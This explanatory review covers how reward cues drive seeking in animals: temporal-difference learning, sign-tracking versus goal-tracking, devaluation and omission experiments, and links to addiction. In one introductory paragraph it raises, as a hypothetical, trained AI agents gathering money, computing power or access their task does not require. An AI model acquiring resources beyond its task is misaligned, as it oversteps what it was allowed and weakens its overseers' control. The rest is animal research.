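# Sign-tracking, goal-tracking and Pavlovian-instrumental transfer: how reward cues drive seeking in animals and whether they could in trained AI agents

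## Learning about cues and learning about actions

In a common experiment on animal learning, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds and retracts. Food pellets then drop into a dish elsewhere in the cage, whatever the rat does. Some rats still go to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, as Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) describe in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of how reward cues affect behaviour. Psychologists call this sign-tracking, because the animal approaches the sign of the food rather than the place where the food will arrive.

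Why does a signal of reward, such as the lever, attract an animal or make it work harder at something it learned to do separately? The question matters partly for medical reasons, because cues that people associate with a drug can bring on a relapse long after they have stopped taking it.

A newer question is whether anything similar could happen in a trained agent, meaning an artificial system trained using rewards. Such agents range from small networks that solve mazes to language models that use a computer. If signals of reward could attract these agents or energize their behaviour, one worry is that an agent might start gathering money, computing power or access that its task does not require. The questions about animals and agents both rest on a distinction between two kinds of learning, and on a short equation that neuroscientists and AI researchers both use.

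### What the reward depends on

In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, and the reward arrives whatever the animal does. In instrumental learning, the animal learns which actions produce which outcomes, and the reward depends on the action. The same cage can be used for both. The arrangement is Pavlovian if the dispenser releases pellets each time the lever slides out, and instrumental if it releases them only when the rat presses the lever. Someone who sees a rat paw at the lever and then eat might not be able to tell which rule is in force.

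The two kinds of learning also lead to behaviour in different ways. In instrumental learning, a rat tries different actions, and those that work become more frequent. *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning* describes Pavlovian responses as defaults that an animal can use without first learning whether they help. Expecting a reward usually leads to approach, and expecting punishment tends to suppress action. For example, a sweet smell that has often come before dessert draws a person towards it, while the sound of a car horn may make them freeze.

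Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of learning nearly always occur together. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* points out that every instrumental arrangement contains a Pavlovian one. Suppose a light signals that pressing a lever will now produce a pellet. A rat can learn that pressing brings food, but on the same trials it can also learn that the light comes before food. Either could explain why it hurries to the lever. A rat can also mistake a Pavlovian arrangement for an instrumental one. If it happens to gnaw the lever just before free pellets arrive, it may learn, wrongly, that gnawing produced them.

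To separate learning about cues from learning about actions, an experimenter has to make them favour opposite behaviour. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger did this with hungry chicks and a moving food bowl. The bowl moved at twice the chick's speed, retreating when the chick ran towards it and following when the chick ran away. The chick could eat only by running away from the food, against its Pavlovian tendency to approach.

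Four terms recur in experiments of this kind. A *cue* is a stimulus that has come to predict reward, as the lever does once pellets have followed it often enough. Psychologists call it a conditioned stimulus, or CS. The *reward* is what the cue predicts, here the pellet, and how much an animal wants it can change from hour to hour. *Extinction* means presenting the cue, or allowing the action, without the reward, as when the lever keeps sliding in but the dispenser is empty. *Devaluation* means making the reward less wanted after training, for instance by letting the rat eat pellets until it is full before putting it back in the cage.

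### Prediction error

How does a lever come to predict a pellet several seconds away? The most influential answer is temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s. It gives each moment a value, V, which is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = expected (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

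Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed.

Waiting for all the future rewards before correcting a prediction would be slow and would need a long memory. The definition offers a short cut. If the values are right, the value now must equal the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. When the learner's estimates break that rule, the size of the mismatch is the prediction error, δ:

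δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then moves V(now) a fraction α of the way towards the corrected figure, so that V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ. Jensen (2023) derives this update in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* as a small step down the gradient of the squared mismatch. V(next) is itself an estimate, so a moment with no reward of its own can gain value once the moment after it has gained some.

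A small example shows what follows from that. The lever is present for an early moment and a late one, and a pellet worth 1 arrives at the end of the late moment. To keep the arithmetic easy, γ is 1 and α is one half. The value of the empty cage before the lever appears is held at 0, because the lever comes at unpredictable times. All values start at 0.

| Trial | Error when the lever appears | Error halfway through | Error when the pellet arrives | Early value after the trial | Late value after the trial |
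|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the first trial the pellet is a complete surprise. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to the late moment's value. On the second trial, moving from the early moment, worth 0, to the late moment, worth 0.5, produces an error of 0.5 before any food has come, and the early moment's value rises to 0.25. On the third trial the lever's appearance produces an error of its own, because the value jumps from 0 to 0.25. The error at the pellet halves with each trial. With enough trials, the whole error occurs when the lever appears and none when the pellet arrives. If the dispenser then fails, the error at the time of the missing pellet is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

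More realistic settings give the same pattern. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) reports a simulation with ten time steps between cue and reward, a discount factor of 0.98 and a learning rate of 0.1. On the first trial, the error was 0 at the cue and 1 at the reward. After 300 trials, it was 0.82 at the cue and 0 at the reward, and leaving out the reward produced an error of −1. The 0.82 is 0.98 to the tenth power, the discount for a reward ten steps away.

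The equation implies that a fully predicted reward teaches nothing further, and animals show this in an effect called blocking. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat that has learned that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. The rat continues to treat the light as a predictor but learns nothing about the sound, however many times the sound comes before food. Because the light already predicts the food, there is no prediction error from which to learn about the sound. The same paper proposed that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons carry the error signal, an idea whose limits are important for understanding sign-tracking.

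Engineers have relied on temporal difference learning as heavily as neuroscientists have. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of most real-world successes of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. Because the two fields share this mathematics, it is reasonable to ask whether reward cues could drive seeking in trained agents as they do in animals.

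A value is only a prediction, so the learner still needs a rule for turning it into behaviour. Jensen sets out two common rules. One works out which action leads to the most valuable next state, and the other learns a separate value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest. Neither rule explains why the rat gnaws the lever. The pellets come whether it gnaws the lever or ignores it, so a learner that only maximises reward has no reason to prefer gnawing. Something added to the prediction must send the rat to the lever.

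### Goal-directed action and habit

A prediction of reward can also take two forms, and the difference becomes visible when the reward loses its appeal. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) gives the example of someone who has just moved house. With a little thought, this person can plan a new route home from work, but when deep in conversation with a friend, they may turn towards the old address. Planning the new route is goal-directed action, which depends on what the action will lead to and how much the person wants that result. The wrong turn is a habit, an action that a familiar situation triggers regardless of the result.

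Watching an animal press a lever for food does not show which of the two is at work, since both produce pressing. Devaluation separates them. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent version of the test. Mice pressed a lever for a sweet nutritional drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. One group had two days on the final training schedule and the other had seven. Before each test, the mice could drink as much as they liked for 45 minutes. They got the flavour they had been working for on one day and the other flavour on another, so that they would be equally full both days. The lever then returned for ten minutes, but pressing it delivered no drink.

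The briefly trained mice pressed much less on the day they were sated with the flavour they had earned by pressing. The mice with longer training pressed about equally on both days, so their pressing no longer depended on whether they wanted that flavour.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) matched each pattern to a type of reinforcement learning, model-based or model-free, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. A model-based learner keeps a map of what leads to what and uses it to work out an action's value when needed. For the mouse, pressing leads to chocolate drink, which is worth little just now, so pressing is worth little too. A model-free learner stores only a single number for pressing, built up from prediction errors like those in the table, with no record of flavour. If that number was 1 after training, it is still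 1 when the mouse is full of chocolate drink, because nothing has happened at the lever to change it.

This is also why the test has to take place in extinction, with the drink withheld. Suppose pressing still delivered the drink, and the drink was now worth only 0.2 to the mouse. The first press would produce an error of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the stored number would start to fall. Within a few presses the model-free learner would behave just like the model-based one. Extinction prevents this, but it also teaches the mouse that pressing no longer works, which would be enough to make pressing fade if the test went on. Keeping the test short limits this decline, and because the decline affects both test days alike, comparing them still shows the effect of the change in the drink's worth.

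Working out values from a map takes time and effort, and small errors in the map add up with every step ahead. Stored numbers are quick to use, but they take many trials to become accurate and are slow to change. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain runs both methods and, for each action, uses whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. One animal can then use both methods within seconds. Drummond and Niv describe rats that had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the experimenters tested the rats while they were full, in extinction (with no food delivered), the rats kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain, the action closer to the food. "Model-free" and "model-based" therefore describe how an animal controls a particular action, and only loosely describe the animal itself.

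Long practice does not reliably produce habits either. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies have found that actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Drummond and Niv note that this is especially likely when an animal chooses between two actions that earn different foods. Producing habits through repetition has been even harder in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that tried and failed. The mouse result is good evidence that habits can form within a week under one particular schedule, but it does not show that any action becomes automatic with enough repetition.

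Psychologists developed the devaluation test for actions, but it also works for cues. The experimenter lets a rat eat its fill of pellets, then slides the lever back into the cage with the dispenser empty. If the rat leaves the lever alone, its earlier interest depended on how much it wanted the pellets. If it gnaws the lever as eagerly as before, the lever's attraction no longer depends on how much the rat wants the food.

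## Sign-tracking: approaching the cue instead of the reward

Psychologists came across sign-tracking while studying how pigeons learn to peck a key, a small disc on the cage wall that lit up and registered pecks. Experimenters normally trained a bird in steps, rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins skipped this training. They lit the key and then gave the pigeon grain from a feeder below it, whether or not the bird had pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials. Most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. The procedure became known as autoshaping, short for automatic shaping.

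The result was awkward for psychologists, who treated pecking a key as a model instrumental action. Here it appeared under a purely Pavlovian rule.

Hearst and Jenkins introduced the term "sign-tracking" in 1974. *Stimulus- and feeder-directed behavior in a long-box* (van Hest, van Haaren and colleagues, 1986) quotes their definition, which covers behaviour "directed toward or away from a stimulus" because of how that stimulus relates to a reward or to its absence. Researchers now mostly use the term for approaching and handling a cue while it is present. Approach still counts as sign-tracking only if it results from the cue's relation to reward, since an animal might approach a light for other reasons.

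### Ruling out other reasons for approach

One such reason is orienting. Animals turn towards things that light up or move, and a curious pigeon might go on to peck them. If orienting were the whole explanation, the light would attract the bird whether or not food followed. Wasserman, Franklin and Hearst tested this in *Pavlovian appetitive contingencies and approach versus withdrawal to conditioned stimuli in pigeons*. They lit the key without giving food, gave light and food at random times, and gave the food before the light, but none of these arrangements produced pecking or consistent approach. Lewon and Domjan describe a similar check with rats, using two levers that slid out of different side walls for 15 seconds at a time. Food always followed one lever and never the other. The rats touched the food lever more than the other, and touched it less once the food stopped.

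Accidental reward is harder to rule out. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons five seconds of food every 15 seconds, whatever they did, and nearly every bird developed some stereotyped routine. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, describe his explanation that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food appears, so it may be doing the same thing when food next arrives. A pigeon could start pecking the key in this way.

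That might explain a second peck but not the first, because food cannot strengthen a peck the bird has not yet made. Brown and Jenkins therefore looked at when the first peck came. Birds were more likely to start pecking when the light came before the food than when the food came first or the two came separately.

Elkan Gamzu and David Williams studied the later pecks in 1971. They presented light and food at unrelated times in one arrangement and gave food only with the light in the other. Van Hest and colleagues point out that a peck was equally likely to coincide with food by accident in both, yet only the birds in the second arrangement pecked. They add that accidental rewards might still help sustain pecking once it has begun.

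Another weakness of the ordinary pigeon cage is that a bird waiting at the feeder is already near the lighted key. Hearst and Jenkins moved the two apart in a long box, and their pigeons still went to the light, even though they lost food by doing so. Van Hest and colleagues repeated the test with 12 pigeons in a box that had the light at one end and the feeder at the other, 60 centimetres away. No peck could lead straight to grain, because the bird first had to cross the box. Birds that went to the light lost less food in this version, because the feeder stayed open for up to 15 seconds until the bird arrived and for four seconds once it started eating. In the conditions that best favoured sign-tracking, five of six birds pecked the light, on roughly a third of trials.

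### Eating the light

Pigeons may peck a lit key because the cue acts as a substitute for the reward and triggers the same response. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food much as they would at the food, which suggests this kind of substitution. Pigeons are useful for testing the idea because they eat and drink with visibly different movements. In *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers*, Jenkins and Moore (1973) recorded birds at the key with high-speed photography, measured the force of each contact, and had judges rate the movements on film and videotape. Hungry birds pecked a key that signalled grain as if taking grain, while thirsty birds made drinking-like movements at a key that signalled water.

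Jenkins and Moore tested whether hunger and thirst, rather than the signals, produced the two movements. Changing which need was stronger did not immediately change how a bird touched the key. They then made pigeons hungry and thirsty at once and showed them two signals in random order, one for food and one for water. Most birds made eating movements at the food signal and drinking movements at the water signal, matching their response to the predicted reward even though their bodily state was the same for both.

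An animal's response to a cue therefore depends partly on the particular reward, but simple substitution does not explain everything. In the two-lever experiment that Lewon and Domjan describe, rats licked and gnawed a lever that signalled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed one that signalled pleasurable electrical stimulation of the brain. Brain stimulation gives a rat nothing to chew or lick, so it is hard to see which response to the reward the rats could have redirected to the lever. Rats that hear a clicker before food also go to the food cup instead of gnawing the clicker. Substitution helps explain what an animal does when it reaches a cue, but it explains much less about whether the animal approaches the cue at all.

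### Animals that would not give up their tokens

Seven years before Brown and Jenkins's experiment, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described behaviour that looks much the same. They had used instrumental methods to train over 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. The training worked in most cases, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the cases in which it broke down.

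The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin for food, which was easy, and then required it to drop the coin into a metal box. The raccoon had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins per reward, the raccoon spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned no food and got worse with time, so the Brelands abandoned their planned display of a raccoon saving money in a piggy bank.

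Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they ran back and forth with one coin after another. Over weeks or months, pig after pig started to drop the coins on the way, root them along the ground with its snout, toss them in the air and drop them again. A pig might eventually need ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and one went so slowly that it did not get enough to eat in a day. When the Brelands made the animal hungrier, the rooting grew stronger.

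Some chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide so that it reached a customer. About a fifth of them began dragging capsules back into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Some did this with more than half the capsules they received, and got no food for it.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". Pigs root to find food, and a raccoon's rubbing may help it strip the shell from a crayfish. In their view, such behaviour gradually displaces whatever an animal has learned to do for food. Autoshaping suggests why the animals directed this behaviour at the coins. The training was instrumental, but the coin also came before food on every successful trial, so the animal could learn to associate the coin with food, as a pigeon does with a lit key. This would explain why the pigs carried their coins neatly at first and rooted at them only later, after the coins had come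 before food many times. It would also explain the effect of hunger, which makes the food predicted by the coin more desirable.

However, the Brelands were reporting on commercial training and describe no comparison animals whose coins never led to food. We therefore cannot tell how much of the rubbing and rooting came from the link with food and how much from a liking for small objects that an animal can grip.

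These cases are still the closest examples in animal research of holding on to a resource that only signals reward. The raccoon clung to its coin, even though the coin was useful only if the raccoon gave it up. But it did not try to collect more coins than the task required. The raccoon and the pigs were slow to spend what they had, which is different from hoarding.

### When touching the cue cancels the reward

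The pigs lost food as a side effect of their rooting. Under an omission schedule, touching the cue cancels the reward on that trial, so an animal gets the most food by never touching the cue. This is the hardest test of sign-tracking because accidental reward can't reinforce the touching.

Fred Sheffield had used the method with salivating dogs. Lewon and Domjan mention one, Vicki, who kept salivating through 800 trials even though she got no food whenever she salivated. David and Harriet Williams applied the method to pigeons in 1969. They lit the key for six seconds and then gave grain, but if the bird pecked the key, the light went off and no grain came. Of ten birds trained under this rule from the start, all began to peck and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had first learned to peck for grain, pecked at a slightly lower rate under the new rule but continued for over 1,000 trials.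 *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which presents a computer model of these experiments, reports that only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available grain.

The experiment left open one way that pecking could have been rewarded. Each peck turned the light off, and on trials without a peck, the light went off just as the grain arrived. The darkening of the key might have become rewarding in itself, in which case a bird that lost its grain still got a small reward for pecking. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, the power of a cue to strengthen a new action that produces only the cue.

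In *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972), Schwartz removed this alternative explanation by leaving the key lit until the feeder closed, so that its darkening signalled the end of food. For two of his four pigeons, pecking also no longer turned off the light. Those two pecked on 66% and 65% of trials, and the other two on 50% and 47%. The most persistent bird therefore lost about two thirds of its grain. Even the least persistent bird pecked more often than ten of the Williamses' 13 birds.

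Pigeons can learn that pecking a key loses them food. In *The Role of the Response-Reinforcer Contingency in Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) gave eight pigeons a red key and a white key. A peck on the red key cancelled the food, while pecks on the white key made no difference. The experimenters set the white key to deliver food as often as the bird was getting it from the red one. Without this matching, pecking on the red key might have faded simply because the cancelled food made the red light a worse predictor of food. With it, both colours predicted food equally often, and the keys differed only in whether a peck cancelled the food. All eight birds pecked the white key substantially more, and they preferred it when both keys lit up together. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds changed their behaviour to match.

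The birds may have been making two kinds of peck. In a companion paper, *Two Different Kinds of Key Peck in the Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams timed how long the beak touched the key. Under the omission rule, nearly all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks that earned food on ordinary instrumental schedules generally lasted two to five times as long. Rewarding long pecks changed how often the birds made them, but rewarding short pecks did not. They proposed that short pecks are part of how pigeons normally feed and that food encourages them directly, while consequences control the long ones.

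Later experiments found that pecking was less persistent. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Some had already spent 14 to 16 sessions with a light that predicted food regardless of pecking, some had spent 168 to 237 sessions with one, and some had briefly learned to peck for food. The omission rule nearly eliminated pecking in every condition, reducing it to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Their model of the decline estimated a final rate close to that of pigeons with no reason to peck. A 1976 experiment by Powell and Kelly, which the website Behaviorist Book Club summarises, had found a similar decline. Six of its eight pigeons eventually pecked little or not at all under the omission rule, though birds with years of training took much longer to stop.

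Part of the disagreement comes from how the experimenters measured pecking. Schwartz reported the percentage of trials with at least one peck, while Sanabria and colleagues reported pecks per minute, so 50% and 1.3 cannot be compared directly. The birds' histories also differed. All 12 of Sanabria's birds had previous training in which pecking did not prevent the reward, so the experiment tested whether an omission rule can eliminate pecking. The Williamses used ten untrained birds to test whether pecking can begin under such a rule, and all ten began to peck. The later work does not overturn that result, which is the best evidence that learning about a cue is enough to produce approach, without any reward for approaching.

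Early reports seem to have overstated how long pigeons keep pecking when pecking cancels the food. Many stop, or nearly stop, if the rule stays in force long enough, though they may still be attracted to the light. Eldridge and Pear tracked pigeons' movements during omission training in 1987, and Behaviorist Book Club's summary reports that the birds pecked less but still leaned towards the key. If so, counting only pecks will understate how attractive the cue remains.

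### What makes a cue attractive

The kind of cue strongly affects whether rats sign-track. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, trained rats with either a lever that slid out for ten seconds or ten seconds of clicking. A food pellet followed each cue, 28 times a session. The rats with the lever mostly pressed it, and the rats with the clicks mostly put their heads into the food tray. Over 95% of rats of this stock sign-track when the cue is a lever, although rats elsewhere divide much more evenly between sign-tracking and goal-tracking. The rats in the clicking group were presumably just as capable of sign-tracking, but they had nothing to approach because the sound filled the cage.

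Animals are therefore more likely to approach a cue they can locate, and seem more likely still to approach one they can also grasp. A rat can bite a lever, much as a pigeon can peck a lit key. The evidence on whether rats approach lights is mixed. Lewon and Domjan cite an experiment in which rats approached a small light that signalled food, while van Hest and colleagues cite one in which rats shown a lit key mostly went to the feeder.

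Sign-tracking also depends on the timing of the cue and the food. In van Hest and colleagues' long box, some birds got food at fixed intervals, every 20 or 40 seconds, and others at variable intervals with the same averages. The experimenters also varied how much of each interval the light was on. With variable intervals, the birds spent more time near the light as it was shortened from the whole interval to the last 15%, or about six seconds out of 40. They pecked it only at 15%. The birds on fixed intervals never pecked the light and spent more time at the feeder's end of the box.

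A brief light after a long wait lets the bird predict food to within a few seconds, which a light that is always on cannot do. With fixed intervals, even a brief light is redundant, because the bird can judge from the time since its last meal that another is coming. This resembles blocking, where an added cue predicts nothing new. The experiment had only three birds per group, and all of them saw the longest light first. Van Hest and colleagues acknowledge that the birds on fixed intervals might have got into the habit of waiting at the feeder before they saw the short light. But Heck and colleagues also report that animals sign-track more when the gaps between trials vary unpredictably, and they link longer gaps to the same kind of uncertainty about timing.

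Animals typically sign-track more strongly and more persistently when food follows only half the lever presentations, chosen at random, than when it follows every one. Heck and colleagues describe this effect as well documented in several species. Predicted reward alone doesn't explain it. If a pellet is worth 1, a lever that precedes it half the time ends up with a value near 0.5, so it should be about half as attractive as a lever that always precedes it. Animals also don't seem to enjoy the gamble, since they almost never choose an uncertain reward over a certain one.

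One possible explanation is that learning never finishes. When the lever is worth 0.5, each pellet produces a prediction error of +0.5 and each missing pellet an error of −0.5. The errors average to zero but do not shrink with practice, and dopamine release stays high. Heck and colleagues object that a continuing error does not by itself explain why the animal puts more effort into the lever. They suggest that an unreliable cue also acts as a challenge, which activates the body's stress systems and makes the animal try harder. The animal could also be approaching more to explore a signal it does not yet understand. They doubt that any single mechanism is enough.

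The finding need not conflict with the long-box result, where the more informative light was more attractive, because the two kinds of uncertainty come at different moments. When an animal doesn't know when food will come, a cue is more useful once it appears. An unreliable cue leaves the animal uncertain even after it appears, though it still carries information, since food comes half the time with it and never without it.

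Unreliable reward may also help explain the results of the omission experiments. A pigeon that pecks on half its trials cancels half its food, which puts it on roughly a 50% schedule, although its pecks rather than chance determine which trials end in food. The rule that punishes pecking could therefore also make the light more attractive.

In one experiment that Heck and colleagues review, rats that started with a highly uncertain reward kept responding more vigorously to cues, regardless of later conditions. Uncertainty also reduces visits to the food dish. When the cue is a light or a tone, animals that wait at the dish do so less once the reward becomes uncertain. When the cue is a lever, many of them leave the dish and start to sign-track.

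## Goal-tracking, and why animals given the same training differ

An animal is goal-tracking when it responds to a cue by going to the place where the reward will arrive, for example by waiting at the food tray while the lever is in the cage. The psychologist Robert Boakes introduced the term in 1977, but the behaviour was familiar long before that. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment from the 1930s in which Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move. Some dogs moved slightly towards the bell and then backed up to eat. Others glanced at it and then stared at the food pan, and others kept looking from one to the other.

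The dogs all had the same training, and rats given the same training vary just as much. Rats that go to the tray when the lever appears and rats that gnaw the lever have both learned that the lever predicts food. Comparing them is therefore a way to separate what a cue predicts from how strongly it attracts the animal.

### Scoring rats with a lever and a tray

In the standard test, a rat first spends a day or two learning to collect pellets from the tray. Five daily sessions with the lever follow, in which it stays out for eight seconds before each pellet. Meyer and colleagues score each session with three comparisons between the lever and the tray, counting only what the rat does while the lever is out:

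Response bias = (lever presses − tray entries) / (lever presses + tray entries)

Probability difference = share of trials with a lever press − share of trials with a tray entry

Latency score = (average delay before entering the tray − average delay before pressing the lever) / 8

The average of the three is the rat's score for the day, which runs from −1 for pure goal-tracking to +1 for pure sign-tracking. The final index averages the scores from days four and five. A rat at +0.5 or above counts as a sign-tracker, one at −0.5 or below counts as a goal-tracker, and the rest are intermediates.

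Suppose a rat presses the lever 60 times and enters the tray 20 times in a session of 25 trials. Its response bias is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. It presses on 20 of the trials and enters the tray on 10, so its probability difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. It takes an average of two seconds to reach the lever and six to reach the tray, so its latency score is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The average of the three scores is 0.47, so a rat that did this on both days would be an intermediate. If it entered the tray 15 times instead of 20 and nothing else changed, it would score 0.5 and be a sign-tracker.

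Meyer and colleagues calculated the index for 1,878 rats from many experiments in their laboratory. They counted 657 sign-trackers (35%), 650 intermediates (35%) and 571 goal-trackers (30%). On the first day, most scores were on the goal-tracking side, probably because the rats had just learned to collect food from the tray. By the fourth and fifth days, the scores clustered towards the two ends of the scale.

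Meyer and colleagues chose the cut-offs, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", after examining the trial-by-trial behaviour of 370 of the rats. Rats that scored above +0.5 or below −0.5 went only to the lever or only to the tray on most trials, while rats in between usually visited both within the same eight seconds. The scale itself also partly causes the clusters at the ends, because a rat that never enters the tray gets a response bias of +1 whether it presses the lever once or a hundred times.

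Other laboratories have not always found two clusters. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, tested 48 rats and found a broad spread of mostly negative scores, with all the rats goal-tracking to some degree. They split the group at its median, −0.47, and called the upper half sign-trackers, although many of these would count as intermediates under Meyer's rule. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, set their cut-offs at −0.33 and +0.33. The labels therefore divide a continuum, and the same rat could be a sign-tracker in one laboratory and an intermediate in another.

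### Trait or stage of training

Meyer and colleagues regard the tendency to sign-track as a stable trait. Part of their evidence comes from two lines of rats selectively bred to differ in how much they moved around an unfamiliar place. The lines also differed in how attractive and rewarding they found food cues, in their impulsivity, and in their responses to drugs. Some of these rats had never taken the lever test, so the test cannot have caused those differences. Heredity probably explains only some of the variation, though, because exploring a new place is unrelated to sign-tracking in ordinary rats.

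Early experience also affects which response rats develop. Hardship before weaning and isolation after it both made sign-tracking more common, while rats raised in more complex cages were more likely to goal-track. Even batches from a single supplier can differ considerably. Meyer and colleagues suggest that breeding practices, handling during shipment and age at weaning could contribute.

The set-up of the test also matters. Morrison and colleagues used sugar solution instead of pellets and sounded a tone as it arrived, and they suspect both changes made the tray more important to their rats. They also used the Long-Evans strain, whereas most earlier work used Sprague-Dawley rats.

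The trait view is harder to defend if individual rats change with training, and studies disagree on whether they do. Meyer and colleagues report that the three groups remained distinct for up to 22 days of training. In Keefer and colleagues' study of 48 Long-Evans rats, 19 were sign-trackers, 14 were intermediates and 15 were goal-trackers after five sessions. By the seventeenth session, 30 were sign-trackers and only eight were goal-trackers. The early sign-trackers had hardly changed, but the early goal-trackers had gradually come to spend more time at the lever and less at the tray.

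Villaruel and Chaudhri (2016), in *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, saw a similar change when the reward was alcohol. They followed 76 Long-Evans rats for 24 sessions in which a lever came before a small drink of 15% alcohol. By the end, 32 rats were sign-tracking, including 13 that had begun as goal-trackers. But 28 were still goal-tracking, so extra training doesn't turn every rat into a sign-tracker. A score taken on days four and five seems to reflect real differences in whether rats will come to prefer the lever and how soon.

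### The same prediction, but a different pull

The evidence suggests that goal-trackers learn no less about the lever than sign-trackers do. Meyer and colleagues report that the two groups develop their preferred responses at similar rates, and that rats given the lever and the food at unrelated times develop neither response. Goal-trackers visit the tray between trials, but by the end of training they visit it much more often while the lever is out. Morrison and colleagues found that their two groups reached the sugar solution equally quickly, about 0.6 seconds after the lever retracted.

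Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel reported in 2009 that the lever itself was a stronger reward for sign-trackers than for goal-trackers. They used a test of conditioned reinforcement, in which the experimenter removes the food and gives the rat two holes to poke its nose into. Poking one hole makes the lever appear briefly, while poking the other does nothing. When Meyer and colleagues reanalysed those data using their index, it correlated at 0.64 with how much the rats preferred the hole that produced the lever, and at 0.62 in data from a second laboratory. The index therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation between rats in this preference.

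This result is hard to explain if a cue's effects depend only on the reward it predicts. In both groups, the lever comes before the same food, equally often and with the same delay. Temporal-difference learning should therefore give the lever the same value for every animal once training is complete, and both groups should work equally hard to see it.

Villaruel and Chaudhri also tested rats that switched from goal-tracking to sign-tracking during training. They ran the nose-poke test on four successive days, with a lever that had signalled alcohol. On the second and third tests, both the rats that had always sign-tracked and those that had switched preferred the hole that produced the lever. The remaining goal-trackers showed no reliable preference. A rat's behaviour late in training therefore predicted how rewarding it found the lever better than its early behaviour did, which suggests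 that the lever becomes rewarding in itself as the animal comes to approach it.

However, the effect was weak: it was not clear on the first test and had disappeared by the fourth, presumably because the lever no longer led to alcohol. Sign-trackers also pressed the lever much more than goal-trackers did whenever it appeared, so they may have been poking as much to get a chance to handle the lever as to see it.

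### Relapse, impulsivity and context

Researchers have studied the difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers so much mainly because it may help predict addiction. Meyer and colleagues review experiments in which researchers classify rats by their response to a food cue, then give them access to cocaine. Sign-trackers are more likely to approach a cue for cocaine, and they work harder to get the drug. To study relapse, experimenters stop supplying the drug until the rats give up responding for it, then present the drug cue again. Sign-trackers resume responding more strongly than goal-trackers. According to Keefer and colleagues, sign-trackers also relapse more when they have to cross an electrified barrier to reach the drug.

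Sign-trackers also tend to be more impulsive, though the link is loose. Meyer and colleagues report that sign-trackers show more impulsive action, such as responding too early when waiting would earn a reward, but not more impulsive choice, such as taking a small reward now over a larger one later. They also report that scores on one test of impulsive action account for about 15% of the variation in attraction to a food cue. *Biased Choice and Incentive Salience* (Le Pelley, Watson and Wiers, 2024) cites other animal studies that do link sign-tracking to impulsive choice, so that link remains unsettled.

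Goal-trackers are also vulnerable to cues. The experiments above used cues such as a lever or a light, which appear briefly and in one place. A drug user's surroundings can also become a cue, and here the pattern may reverse. Villaruel and Chaudhri cite work in which the place where rats had taken a drug triggered relapse more readily in goal-trackers. The review *Retrieval-Extinction and Relapse Prevention* reports that goal-trackers also learn more readily about contextual cues, although not every laboratory has been able to repeat the finding. If the finding holds up, sign-tracking is a better guide to which kind of cue will affect an animal most than to how strongly cues affect it overall.

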